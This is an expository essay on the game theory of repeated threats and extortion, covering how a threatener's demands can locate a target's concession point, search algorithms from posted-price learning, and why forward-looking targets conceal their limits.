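# Using repeated threats to learn a bargaining partner's concession point, and whether to refuse those who try

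## Threats, demands and the concession point

Game theory treats a demand made under threat as a form of bargaining. When the same two parties meet repeatedly, each answer also gives the party making the demands some evidence of how far the other will give way, which it can use to choose its next demand. Suppose a man comes to a small delivery firm on the first of every month and threatens to burn a van unless the firm pays the sum he names. The firm knows it would pay up to 60 to save the van, but the man does not. If he asks for 30 and gets it, he also learns that 30 was not too much.

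The man is the *threatener* and the firm is the *target*. A demand is what the threatener asks for. A threat is the harm, or the refusal to trade, that the threatener says will follow if the target refuses. The firm's 60 is its *concession point*: the largest demand it would meet, in a single round with no future, rather than suffer the threatened outcome. The single round matters because a target that expects more visits may refuse sums it would otherwise pay, for fear that paying today will raise tomorrow's demand (economists call this the ratchet effect). A *probe* is a demand that the threatener makes at least partly to learn the concession point from the reply, and a threatener that makes probes is a *prober*.

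Businesses in some places routinely pay extortion. Brown, Montero and colleagues (2024), in *Market Structure and Extortion*, studied 51,576 payments that a single wholesale distributor in El Salvador made to gangs between March 2012 and March 2019. Before delivering in gang territory, a driver stopped, met a gang representative and telephoned the distributor's security team, which confirmed the amount. Sometimes the two sides set the amount in advance, often for two months or less. Payments ranged from $0.50 to $140 and were higher when the truck carried more valuable goods. This pattern is consistent with the gangs guessing the distributor's concession point from what they could observe about it, but does not establish that they also learned from its responses to earlier demands.

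### Pure bargaining and commitment

The payoffs alone do not fix the monthly sum at 30 rather than 5 or 59. The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, called this kind of problem pure bargaining. Both sides prefer any outcome within some range to no agreement, and within that range each side decides mainly by what it expects the other to accept. Whatever point they settle on, at least one of them would have conceded more if pressed, and the other knows it.

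Schelling looked for the answer in tactics, above all in *commitment*, the ability to bind one's own later actions so that others can rely on them. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. Saying so proves little, but the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeit $5,000 on paying anything above $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The bet works only if the seller knows about it, and the seller may offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from it. If the seller has meanwhile made a binding commitment to $19,000, there is no sale.

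The house example shows that a bargainer can change their own concession point. By making the bet, the buyer created a limit that he could otherwise only have asserted. Schelling thought that when neither side knows the other's limit, an opening stage of discovery and misrepresentation quickly merges with the making of commitments. A threatener may therefore be trying to learn a concession point while the target is changing it. Among the features of a negotiation that deserve attention, Schelling also listed whether a bargainer risks any penalty for sending in a sham bidder, who makes offers only to find out where the opponent stands.

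### What the threatener believes

A party's *type* is its private characteristics, such as a high or low concession point. The delivery firm's case has two versions, which differ only in what the threatener knows about the other party's type. In the first, it knows that the concession point is between 0 and 100; in the second, it knows that the point is either 20 or 60. The true concession point is 60 per round in both versions.

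Each side's *discount factor* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives next round's payoff relative to this round's. With monthly rounds and a factor of 0.9, a payment of 60 next month counts as 54 today, and 60 every month forever, starting now, counts as 600. Impatience lowers the factor, and so does a chance that the parties will never meet again.

Much of the theory lets only the uninformed side make offers. Wolitzky (2024) explains why in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, a set of MIT lecture slides. When a party with private information makes offers, each offer is also a signal, and the model then has so many equilibria that clean results are hard to get. In the slides' basic model, a seller names a price every period to a buyer who alone knows how much they value the good. A buyer with valuation *v* who accepts price *p* in period *t* receives δ^(t−1)(*v*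 − *p*), where δ is the discount factor, and the game ends. The delivery firm, by contrast, faces a new demand a month after it pays, so if accepting reveals the firm's type, it can cost the firm money for years.

The usual solution concept is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each party does the best it can from every point onward, given its beliefs and the other's strategy. Each party also updates its beliefs from observed actions using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, wherever that rule applies.

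In the 20-or-60 version, suppose the threatener starts at even odds and demands 40. If a target with a concession point of 60 always pays and a target with 20 always refuses, the types *separate*, and one answer reveals the target's type. If the 60 type pays only half the time, the chance that the target is a 60 type and refuses is 0.25, and the chance that it is a 20 type and refuses is 0.5. After a refusal, the threatener should therefore put the chance of facing a 60 type at 0.25/0.75, or one third. If both types always refuse, they *pool*, and the odds stay even.

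Under pooling, a payment of 40 has probability zero, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0 and doesn't determine what the threatener should believe after seeing one. Ohio State University's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* explains that the solution concept then counts any belief as consistent. But whether the 60 type does well to refuse depends partly on what the threatener would conclude if that type paid, so the theory's prediction can depend on a belief about something that never happens in equilibrium.

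### Credibility

The van owner will pay only if it thinks the van might burn. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs if the opponent acts against one's wishes. He contrasts it with a promise, which is costly to its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat is costly when it fails. The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and destroys all of Bob's money, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button gains her nothing in this encounter. A threat is *credible* when the target has reason to expect the threatener to carry it out anyway.

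Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, says a threatener can overcome the difficulty in four ways: binding itself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, or appearing irrational. The philosopher Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, adds two possibilities. The threatener may simply enjoy doing the harm, so the difficulty does not arise, or it may accept a loss now because of what others will expect of it in later rounds.

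Doubt about whether a threat is credible also makes refusals harder to interpret. A target with a concession point of 60 that sees a three-in-four chance of the van being burned if it refuses will pay at most 45, even if it expects no later threats. If it refuses to pay 50, the threatener cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the target has a low concession point or doubts the threat.

### Trade threats and extortion

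The threatener could instead be a fuel supplier that each month offers the firm fuel at a take-it-or-leave-it price *p*. The fuel is worth 60 to the firm. This is also a demand with a threat attached, since the supplier will withhold the fuel if the firm refuses. Such threats to walk away are common in haggling. But a firm that refuses is no worse off than if the supplier had never approached it. *Extortion*, by contrast, is a threat that leaves the target worse off than if the threatener had never approached it.

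The difference is in how the parties rank the outcomes. In extortion, the threatener likes the target's surrender best, while the target would rather have had no threat. Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than dropping it or never making it, and leaves the target worse off than if there had been no threat. A mere refusal to trade fails this last condition. Alice's threat to press the button meets all of them. With no threat, she and Bob each have $10,000. If Bob surrenders, Alice has $11,000 and Bob has $9,000. If she presses the button, she has $9,500 and Bob has nothing.

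For the delivery firm, counting no contact as zero and taking the threat as certain, the payoffs in one round are these:

| Outcome for the firm | Fuel at price *p* | Demand of *p* to spare the van |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0 | 0 |
| Firm agrees | 60 − *p* | −*p* |
| Firm refuses | 0 | −60 |
| Gain from agreeing rather than refusing | 60 − *p* | 60 − *p* |

The line between threats and offers is disputed because it depends on a baseline, and people choose baselines differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, threats and offers have the same logical form: one party will bring about some consequence if and only if the other does some act. "Your money or your life" is a threat from a robber but may be an offer from a company selling a life-saving drug. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested comparing the proposal with the normal or expected course of events, then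 described a case where what usually happens differs from what morally ought to happen. A slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating in return for some act. This is an offer compared with what the slave has come to expect, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat a person.

The same ambiguity affects any threatener that keeps coming back. After two years of monthly visits, the target expects the next one, so if the baseline is simply what is expected to happen, "50 this month and the van is safe" starts to look like a service at a price. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* is the standard work, would ask instead whether the proposal leaves the target worse off than it ought to be, which is often a question about its rights. Under this test, repetition doesn't turn a threat into an offer, but the parties may disagree about rights as well. According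 to the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt objects that the expected course of events can also make an offer look like a threat, since a merchant who raises prices makes customers worse off than they were but has only made them a poorer offer.

Comparing with no contact classifies both the merchant and the monthly visitor correctly, and this baseline does not shift as payments become routine. It works less well when the relationship is old and both sides need it. If a company wants to cut pay and the union threatens to strike, the union can call the existing wage the default, the company can say the default is a firm that stays profitable, and nobody can observe what either would have had without the other. Small cases can be just as unclear. Schiller describes someone who says, while friends choose a film, that they may just go home. Going home would suit nobody, and whether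 it is a refusal to trade or a harm depends on whether the evening together already counted as settled.

### What carries over

The bottom row of the table is the same in both columns. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, with the threatener's restraint as the good being sold. For concealment, the two cases match exactly if the threat is certain and the firm cannot leave. A firm that wants to pass for one with a concession point of 20 gives up 60 − *p* whenever it refuses *p*, and saves the same amount later if the disguise works, whether *p* buys fuel or safety. Results about when a target hides its type therefore hold for both trade and extortion.

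The threatener's side matches the supplier's less closely, because burning a van has a cost. Let *q* be the probability that the concession point is 60 rather than 20, and suppose for one round that the threatener always carries out its threat, at a cost *c*. Demanding 20 brings in 20 for certain. Demanding 60 brings in 60*q* − *c*(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 20 only if *q* exceeds (20 + *c*)/(60 + *c*). A supplier that can store its fuel until it finds another buyer has *c* = 0 and should try the high price once *q* passes one third. A threatener for whom each fire costs 20 should wait until *q* passes one half. After a refusal, the supplier is tempted to come back with a lower price, while the threatener is tempted to do nothing and save the 20.

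The option to leave affects the two cases differently. A party's *outside option* is what it gets if it leaves the relationship. Wolitzky notes that in trade, giving buyers an outside option of positive value changes the outcome completely. The seller sets the price it would choose if it could make only one offer, buyers who value the good above that price accept, and the rest leave. Nobody waits for a discount, because the seller would never price below the lowest valuation still in the market. The buyer with that valuation would therefore gain nothing by staying and would have done better to leave already.

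A target of extortion that can get out of reach without loss does better by escaping than by paying any sum, so escape can end the demands. Schelling remarked that a racketeer cannot sell protection if he cannot find his customer at home, but added that the target has to be unavailable before the threatener commits itself. The Salvadoran distributor had no such escape. Each gang generally controlled its territory alone, so the firm could not choose which one to pay, and according to Brown and colleagues, trucks could pass through an area without paying only if they made no delivery there.

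## How a series of threats locates the concession point

Each round, a target that cannot leave must pay or refuse. Ellsberg represented such an encounter as a table of payoffs in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. In the simplest version the target is *myopic*, which means it thinks only of the present round. Let *d* be the demand, *h* the harm to the target if the threatener carries out the threat, and *r* the target's estimate of the chance of that. The target loses *rh* on average by refusing and *d* by paying, so if it goes by averages, it pays when *d* is at most *rh*. Its concession point for that threat is *rh*. The delivery firm, with 60 to lose, pays up to 30 if it puts the chance of the fire at one half.

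Ellsberg called successful blackmail an art because the payoffs and risks are subjective estimates. A threatener that can repeat its demands needs less of this art, because each answer from a myopic target shows whether the demand was above or below *rh*.

### Raising the demand or raising the threat

The threatener can keep the threat fixed and raise the demand. If the fire is certain, the firm pays 10, 20 and so on up to 60, then refuses 70, so its concession point is at least 60 but below 70.

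The threatener can also keep the demand fixed at 30 and raise the chance of a fire. The firm refuses when that chance is 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, because even 40 percent of 60 is only 24, and it pays at 50 percent. The threatener can infer that 30 is more than 40 percent of the harm and at most 50 percent of it, so the harm is between 60 and 75. Both methods find the point where the demand *d* equals the concession point *rh*, the first by raising *d* and the second by raising *r*.

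Raising the threat is likely to do much more damage than raising the demand. A threatener that raises its demand collects money until the firm first refuses. If it raises its threat instead, the firm refuses every time until the threat is large enough to make it pay. If the threatener carries out each of the four failed threats with the announced probability, the chance that at least one van burns before the firm pays anything is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 70 percent.

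The threatener could raise the severity of the threat instead of its probability, threatening a tyre, then a windscreen, then the van. This requires what Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, call a divisible threat. Their example is a large conventional arsenal, as opposed to a nuclear capability. Similarly, a manager who can impose small penalties has a divisible threat, but one who can only dismiss people does not. A party with an indivisible threat can still make it probabilistic by taking some visible action that leads to war with a small probability, which they compare to shooting over someone's head.

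Inferring a harm of at least 60 from a 50 percent risk works only if both sides agree on what the risk was. *We Haven't Got But One More Day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019) describes brinkmanship as creating a risk of catastrophe high enough to deter the adversary but low enough to be acceptable to oneself. It argues that both sides lost control over that risk in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A threatener that loses control of the risk may get its way and still learn little about how much harm the target would have borne. It may also reach the largest risk it can accept itself before the target gives in, in which case it learns only that the target's concession point is higher.

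### How much each answer reveals

From here on, the threat is fixed and certain, and only the demand changes. Suppose the threatener knows that the firm's concession point is between 0 and 100 and thinks every value equally likely. If the firm pays 50 and then refuses 75, its concession point is at least 50 but below 75. Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, describes the same search by a seller facing a single buyer. The bottom of the interval is the last price the buyer accepted, or zero if the buyer has accepted none, and the top is the last price the buyer refused, or the maximum if the buyer has refused none.

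A yes-or-no reply carries at most one *bit* of information on average, the amount gained from learning the result of a fair coin flip. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet (2018), in *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations*, note that a seller who posts a price learns only whether the buyer bought, not the buyer's valuation. If the threatener thinks the firm will pay with probability *y*, the average information in the reply is −*y* log₂ *y* − (1 − *y*) log₂(1 − *y*) bits. This is largest when *y* is one half, so the most informative demand is the median of the threatener's beliefs, the sum it thinks is equally likely to be above or below the firm's concession point. In this example, a demand of 50 yields one bit, while a demand of 10, which the threatener expects the firm to pay nine times in ten, yields 0.47.

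The choice of demand affects how much the threatener collects as well as how much it learns. If the concession point in the example is either 20 or 60, any demand above 20 and up to 60 separates the two types equally well. A threatener facing a myopic target should therefore ask for 60 rather than 40, since it learns just as much and collects 20 more if the target agrees.

### Seven rounds with the delivery firm

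A firm's concession point is 60, and each month a threatener makes a demand that halves the interval in which that point could lie. The firm pays the first demand, 50, and refuses the next two, 75 and 62.5. It then pays 56.25 and 59.4 but refuses 60.9 and 60.2, which are slightly too high. After seven months, the threatener has collected about 166 and met four refusals, and the remaining interval is 0.8 wide.

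Another threatener starts by demanding 10 and raises the demand by 10 each month. The firm pays six times, for a total of 210, and refuses 70. This threatener has earned more than the one who used halving, but has located the concession point much less precisely, somewhere between 60 and 70. If each fire costs the threatener 20, the steps of 10 net 190 and halving nets about 86.

A demand slightly below the concession point loses only the difference, while a demand slightly above it loses the whole payment. Paes Leme and Schneider (2018), in *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes*, show how much this asymmetry matters. If a searcher lost only the distance between each guess and the truth, in either direction, halving the range of possible values with each guess would work very well. The errors would shrink by half each time, so the total loss would stay below a fixed limit however long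 the search went on. A seller or threatener who halves the range does not get this benefit, because a late refusal loses as much as an early one.

The second month shows the trade-off. The firm has just paid 50, so the threatener thinks the firm's concession point is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100. Demanding 50 again brings in 50 for certain. Demanding 50 + *s* brings in, on average, (50 + *s*)(50 − *s*)/50 = 50 − *s*²/50, so the expected sacrifice grows with the square of the step. Demanding 75 sacrifices an expected 12.5 this month for one bit of information. Demanding 56.25 sacrifices less than 0.8 for 0.54 bits, which is more than half of the information for a sixteenth of the cost. With a fire cost of 20, the expected sacrifices rise to 22.5 and 3.3.

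A party that wants only an agreement, whatever the terms, has no reason to keep searching once it gets one. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Pricing in Two-Sided Markets*, study a platform that sets prices for one seller and one buyer and wants them to trade. Any price that both accept captures the entire gain from trade. The platform can find such a price by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices, and its total loss stays below a fixed amount however many rounds follow. But a threatener wants as much money as it can get, and a payment doesn't show how much more the target would have paid.

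Some threats can be refused only once. In Schwarz and Sonin's model, for instance, the game ends when a war starts. If the threatener intends to carry out such a threat, it gets no more answers after the first refusal. Seven demands can then divide the range into at most 8 intervals. The maximum rises to 29 if the threatener can take two refusals, and to 128 if there is no limit on refusals.

### Kleinberg and Leighton's algorithm

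In 2003, the computer scientists Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton worked out how a seller should search when refusals cost this much. The IEEE Computer Society credited their paper, *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve*, with starting the study of learning from posted prices in its *Test of Time 2003 Award*. The paper covers three cases: all buyers have the same valuation, their valuations are independent draws from one distribution, or an adversary chooses their valuations. The first case matches a myopic target with a fixed concession point.

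Kleinberg and Leighton measured a search by its *regret*, the income the seller loses by not knowing the buyer's valuation from the start. If the valuation is *v*, the regret is *v* minus what the buyer paid, added up over all *T* rounds. Valuations are scaled so that the largest possible one is 1. The seller keeps an interval of width Δ that must contain *v*, and raises the price from the bottom of the interval in steps of about Δ². When the buyer refuses, *v* must lie within the last step, so that step becomes the new interval and the seller starts again with much smaller steps. If the buyer accepts every price, the top step becomes the new interval. Once the interval is narrower than 1/*T*, the seller charges the price at the bottom of it in every remaining round.

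The bound on regret follows from adding up the losses in one pass through an interval:

- An interval of width Δ holds at most 1/Δ steps of size Δ². Each accepted price loses at most Δ, so all of them together lose at most 1.
- At most one refusal ends the pass, and it also loses at most 1.
- The pass squares the width. Starting from 1/2, the widths run 1/4, 1/16, 1/256, 1/65,536.

The seller therefore loses at most 2 per pass, and because each pass squares the width, about log₂ log₂ *T* passes are enough to bring it down to 1/*T*. The final price then loses at most 1/*T* per round, or 1 in total. For 65,536 rounds this means 4 passes, while halving to the same width takes 16 steps, any of which may end in a refusal. This is why halving has regret of order log *T*, while Kleinberg and Leighton's search has regret of order log log *T*. Larger steps would risk more refusals, and smaller ones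 would make the seller learn too slowly. Kleinberg and Leighton also proved that no algorithm can improve on log log *T* by more than a constant factor.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues present the method as a short program, which they call cautious search, and state that its regret is at most 3 ln ln *T* + 8, with at most log log *T* refusals. Cautious search would demand 50, 75, 56.25, 62.5, 56.6, 57.0 and 57.4 from the delivery firm in the first seven months. The table compares it with the other two searches over ten years, or 120 rounds, assuming that each threatener settles on its highest accepted demand when its search ends. The last column repeats the comparison for a firm whose concession point is 69. The figures exclude the cost of fires.

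| Search | Refusals in 7 rounds | Collected in 7 rounds | Interval left | Income lost in 120 rounds, point at 60 | Income lost in 120 rounds, point at 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 4 | 166 | 0.8 | 325 | 330 |
| Steps of 10 | 1 | 210 | 10 | 210 | 1,290 |
| Cautious search | 2 | 277 | 5.1 | 235 | 205 |

Steps of 10 do best against a concession point of 60 only because 60 is one of the demands. If the concession point is 69, the same threatener settles for 60 and loses 9 every month. Cautious search does reasonably well in both cases. For a series this short, though, its formal guarantee is loose, allowing a loss of about 1,270 on the firm's scale, several times what the search actually loses. The log log *T* result mainly describes how slowly the loss grows over thousands or millions of rounds, which a website selling advertisements has but few extortionists do.

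Counting a loss for each fire does not change the order of the bound, because a cautious search leads to so few refusals. The analysis makes two other assumptions that matter more. The first is that the buyer does not exploit the seller's behaviour. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) points out that Kleinberg and Leighton assumed this, and Drutsa notes that a strategic buyer may mislead the search. The second is that the buyer's valuation stays fixed.

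If the concession point varies, a single answer shows only whether the firm would concede at that moment. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues handle this by having the seller post each price several times in a row. Suppose the firm is short of cash in one month out of four, at random, and will then pay less. To have a 95 percent chance of catching such a month, the threatener must make each demand 11 times. With monthly visits, testing each demand takes almost a year, so ten years allow only ten different demands. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also prove that when buyers' valuations can take three or more values, no pricing method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. A precise search therefore needs either a very steady concession point or very frequent rounds.

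### Learning without probing

A threatener can learn about a target without probing, as the Salvadoran gangs could by finding out what was on a truck. It can also learn from demands it would have made anyway. In the example, a threatener that cared only about the current month would also open with 50, because that maximises its expected income from a single round. It would learn something from the answer, but if the target paid, it would keep demanding 50 forever. The later demand of 75 is a probe, because the threatener gives up 12.5 of expected income that month to learn from the answer.

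### What the demand reveals about the threatener

*The Scope of Demands*, by the political scientist Trager, studies what a target can also learn about a threatener from the size of its demand, even when the demand takes nothing to make. In 1859 Piedmont-Sardinia was preparing to fight Austria for territory in Italy, and other powers proposed that Austria pull its troops back from the border in return for Piedmontese demobilisation. Austria insisted in private that Piedmont demobilise first. The British ambassador then gave up hope of a compromise, even though Austria would have liked this larger concession whether or not it was willing to fight for it. Trager argues that by asking for more, Austria was giving up a compromise that Piedmont was much more likely to accept. A state content with the compromise would not have wanted to run that risk.

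In Trager's model, a threatener and a target each have low, medium or high resolve, which the other cannot see. The threatener sends a message, the target makes a small, middle or full concession, and the threatener accepts it or goes to war. In the equilibrium Trager studies, only a highly resolved threatener demands the full concession. In one set of parameter values, war is worth 0.35 to the threatener, and the target would make the full concession with probability 0.2 and at least the middle one with probability 0.6. A threatener of medium resolve values the middle concession at about 0.54 and the full one at about 0.77. Demanding the middle concession is then worth 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.35, or 0.46, while demanding the full one is worth 0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.35, or 0.43. This threatener does better by demanding the middle concession, even though doing so reveals that it is not highly resolved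 and makes the target think it more likely to settle for even less.

The target can learn about the threatener from the size of its demand only if both sides gain from a peaceful settlement and a larger demand is less likely to succeed even when the target believes the threat. If threateners expect the target to give in completely, every type of threatener demands the maximum, and the target learns nothing from the demand. An intermediate settlement must also be possible. If the target can only meet one particular demand or refuse it, the threatener doesn't risk getting less by asking for more, and this kind of signalling fails.

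Trager classified the inferences that British officials drew from private diplomacy, using government documents from 1855 to 1914. Almost 5 percent rested on the observation that a state's high demands put an agreement at risk. That share is modest, and it doesn't measure whether the officials were right. At a conference in 1906, for example, Germany insisted that France give up control of the Moroccan police and refused to look for a compromise. The British inferred that Germany was resolved to get the full concession, but Germany later gave ground on the police to keep the conference going.

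A single demand can both signal resolve and probe the target, but these aims can conflict. Austria's demand was informative because it stood to lose the compromise. A prober that can return next month with a lower figure loses only one month's payment, so the target should learn less about a known prober's resolve from a high demand. When the halving threatener drops from 75 to 62.5 after a refusal, the target also learns that the threatener would rather have 62.5 than hold out for 75.

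### Salami tactics

*Salami tactics* is the practice of taking a large gain in slices, each too small to be worth resisting. For example, a man might move his garden fence a metre into his neighbour's land every spring because the neighbour would go to court over ten metres but not over one. To an observer, this looks much like a cautious search for the concession point, since both involve a run of small increases and no refusals. But a prober who learned the concession point would stop searching and demand that much at once. The man with the fence would keep moving it a metre a year even if he knew exactly how large a move would bring a lawsuit, because he profits from keeping each slice small and doesn't need to learn anything from his neighbour's silence.

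Each concession can also change the target's bargaining position. Schwarz and Sonin observe that a strong party grows stronger with each transfer it receives. They list the concessions that European powers made to Hitler from 1933, which began with the postponement of war debt payments and included the launch of a German air force and the occupation of the Sudetenland in 1938. Each concession left Germany better able to fight over the next one. An interval search would go wrong in such a case because it assumes that a sum the target refused last year is still too much this year. Hitler's series of demands may well have served as a probe too, because he could see each time that the other powers had not fought.

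## Why a target that looks ahead conceals its concession point

The searches described so far work because the firm answers each demand as if it were the last. A firm that expects more visits has a reason to refuse, and the strength of that reason depends on how much weight the firm gives to later months. The 20-or-60 example is simple enough to work this out exactly.

A weak target has a concession point of 60, and a strong target has a concession point of 20. The threatener first demands an amount *d* between 20 and 60, which a strong target refuses. A payment therefore proves that the target is weak, and the threatener demands 60 every month from then on. If the threatener expects a weak target to pay, it concludes from a refusal that the target is strong and demands 20 every month.

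A weak target that pays *d* is better off by 60 − *d* this month than if it had suffered the harm. It gains nothing later, because for a weak target paying 60 is no better than losing the van. If it refuses, it gains nothing this month but 40 in every later month. With a discount factor of δ, those later gains are worth 40(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) today, which adds up to 40δ/(1 − δ). A weak target therefore pays only if

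60 − *d* ≥ 40δ/(1 − δ).

At a discount factor of 0.2, the right-hand side is 10, so a weak target pays any demand up to 50. The threatener can demand 50 and learn the target's type from one answer. At a discount factor of one third, the limit falls to 40. At 0.5, the right-hand side reaches 40, and a weak target refuses any demand above 20. A strong target also pays demands up to 20, so the threatener can't tell the two types apart when a weak target pays.

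This is the ratchet effect in its simplest form, and the cutoff of one half does not depend on the numbers 20 and 60. A weak target that accepts any demand above the lower concession point gains less than the gap between the two points, while a successful refusal brings it the whole gap every later month. At a discount factor of one half, all the later months together count for as much as the present one, so the weak target does better by refusing at that factor or higher. One half is a very low factor for monthly visits, and would fit a firm that sees an even chance each month that the visits will stop.

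At 0.9 a successful refusal is worth 360, so the threatener would have to pay a weak target 300 to make it reveal itself. That would not work either, because a strong target would also accept the 300 and then refuse to pay 60 the next month. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2025) calls this the "take-the-money-and-run" strategy. The paper studies a manager who wants to find out which workers are able. An able worker who reveals their ability may get more work or a lower rate of pay, so they have the same reason to hold back as the weak target.

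The threatener could also refuse to be convinced and demand 50 again. Each month it does so, it loses the 20 that either type would have paid, and a weak target will wait if it expects the threatener to give up. The result therefore depends on how long the threatener would persist, which is easiest to determine when both sides know which round is the last.

### Counting back from the last round

Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, studied a seller and a buyer whose private valuation is revealed as they trade. In one version, the seller rents out a good one period at a time and cannot commit to future prices. The buyer's valuation is either high or low, and a high valuation is likely enough that the seller would charge the high price if there were only one round. Hart and Tirole showed that if the discount factor is above one half and there are many rounds,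 the seller instead charges the low price until close to the end, as Buehler, Epper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamic Pricing in Bilateral Relationships*.

In one example, the fuel supplier trades with the firm for exactly 120 months. The two types are equally likely, both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, and there is no cost when the firm refuses.

- In month 120 a weak firm has nothing left to protect and pays 60. If the supplier still thinks the odds are even, it asks for 60 and expects 30, which is better than a certain 20.
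- In month 119 a weak firm can gain 40 in the final month by refusing, which is worth 36 to it now. It therefore pays up to 24. If the supplier asks for 24 and then for 60 or 20 depending on the answer, it expects 48 over the two months. If it asks for 20 and then 60, it expects 47.
- In month 118 a convincing refusal would be worth 68.4 to a weak firm, more than any price above 20 could make up for. The supplier could at best ask for 27.6, which a weak firm would accept half the time. That brings in about 58 over the last three months, compared with 63 from asking for 20 and waiting.
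- In every earlier month there is even more to protect, and the supplier asks for 20.

The supplier thus charges 20 for 118 months, learns the firm's type in month 119 and uses that knowledge in month 120. Its one successful probe raises its expected income over the last two months by 1.

Klaus Schmidt's *Commitment through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Game* (1993) extended this kind of result to any number of types. In his game, the buyer makes the offers and only the seller knows its own cost. Until the very end of the game, the seller can credibly threaten to reject any price below the highest cost it might have. Applied to threats, this means that every target behaves like the strongest one. The result holds whenever the seller's discount factor is above 0.5, although an earlier working paper, Schmidt's *Commitment through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated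 Bargaining Model*, stated it for all discount factors. Some such condition is needed because, in the 20-or-60 example, a weak target with a discount factor of 0.2 reveals that it is weak at the first demand.

The incentive to conceal is so strong here because the same good comes up for sale every month. A buyer who could buy it once and for all would wait only in the hope of a lower price. Liang's *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, a set of lecture notes on Hart and Tirole's paper, ranks the seller's profits as highest when the seller can commit to its prices, lower when it sells outright without commitment, and lowest when it rents without commitment. An extortionist would therefore do better to sell permanent safety for a lump sum than to collect monthly, if the target could believe that he would stay away.

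### What a threatener gains by binding itself

When the concession point is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, probing reduces what the threatener can expect to collect, even over two rounds. Suppose that neither side discounts future payments and the threatener loses nothing when a target refuses. It could demand 50 in both rounds and expect 25 from each, for a total of 50. But if it can adjust its second demand after seeing the first answer, the target will expect it to do so. In equilibrium, the threatener first demands 30, and only targets with a concession point of at least 60 pay. It then demands 60 from those that paid and 30 again from those that refused, for an expected total of 45.

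The delivery firm, whose concession point is exactly 60, is indifferent between paying and refusing. If it pays 30 now, it gains 30 and then faces a demand that leaves it nothing, while if it refuses, it gains nothing now and 30 next time. Targets with concession points between 30 and 60 refuse an opening demand they would have met in a single round. The threatener expects 45 in total, 5 less than if it could not learn.

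*Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) models *n* rounds of sales to a buyer whose valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A seller who can commit to all future prices asks for 0.5 every time and earns *n*/4. A seller who can't commit at all earns a constant amount, however many rounds there are. A seller who promises not to raise the price once the buyer has paid it, but remains free to lower it, earns about the square root of *n*/2.

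The promise helps because it removes the penalty for paying. In the 20-or-60 example, a weak target that pays *d* under such a promise keeps 60 − *d* every month, not just once. It then pays if 60 − *d* is at least 40δ, which means up to 24 at a discount factor of 0.9. The table gives the threatener's expected total, without any cost for refusals. The first column assumes even odds and a discount factor of 0.9 for both sides. The second puts Devanur and colleagues' results on the firm's scale of 0 to 100, without discounting.

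| What the threatener can promise | 20 or 60, rounds without end | 0 to 100, 120 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | A constant, whatever the number of rounds |
| Never to raise a demand after a payment | 210 | About 680 |
| Every future demand | 300 | 3,000 |

Even with the promise, targets hold out for a long time. In a 120-round game, the threatener opens with a demand of about 11, yet only targets with a concession point above about 94 give in at once. The rest wait for the demand to fall further. In a two-round game, the threatener expects 45 with or without the promise.

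The threatener in the bottom row of the table does not probe. It demands 60 every month in the first column and 50 in the second, whatever the target answers. Devanur and colleagues trace this to a 1984 result by the economists David Baron and David Besanko that a seller without commitment can never earn more than one with full commitment, and that a fully committed seller does best by repeating its best single-round price. Against a target that looks ahead, then, a threatener earns less when it is free to use what it learns.

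The cost of carrying out threats limits how far this helps an extortionist. If each fire costs the threatener 20, all three figures in the first column come to 200, because demands that target only the weak are refused more often. The lack of enforcement is also a limit. Devanur and colleagues give the example of telephone and internet companies, whose one- and two-year contracts amount to promises not to raise the price, but no court will hold an extortionist to such a contract.

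The threatener can get the same advantage if he cannot remember which firms have paid him. He then cannot raise the demand on those firms, so a weak firm can safely pay him 60. Liang notes that a seller who cannot tell buyers apart likewise earns as much from renting without commitment as with it.

Dealing with many targets at once may also help. In Ekmekci and colleagues' model, a manager can commit only to the current period's contract, but all the workers can see whether she keeps her earlier promises. If she exploits a worker too soon after they reveal their ability, the others stop revealing theirs. In the best arrangement, the able workers come forward a few at a time, so the manager always has something to lose by breaking a promise. She overpays each one for a while, then pays only their cost. If the parties are patient, this works as long as the information still to come is worth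 more than it costs to keep her promises to those who have already come forward. A gang with many firms on its territory could restrain itself for the same reason, if the firms talk to one another.

### Search algorithms against a strategic target

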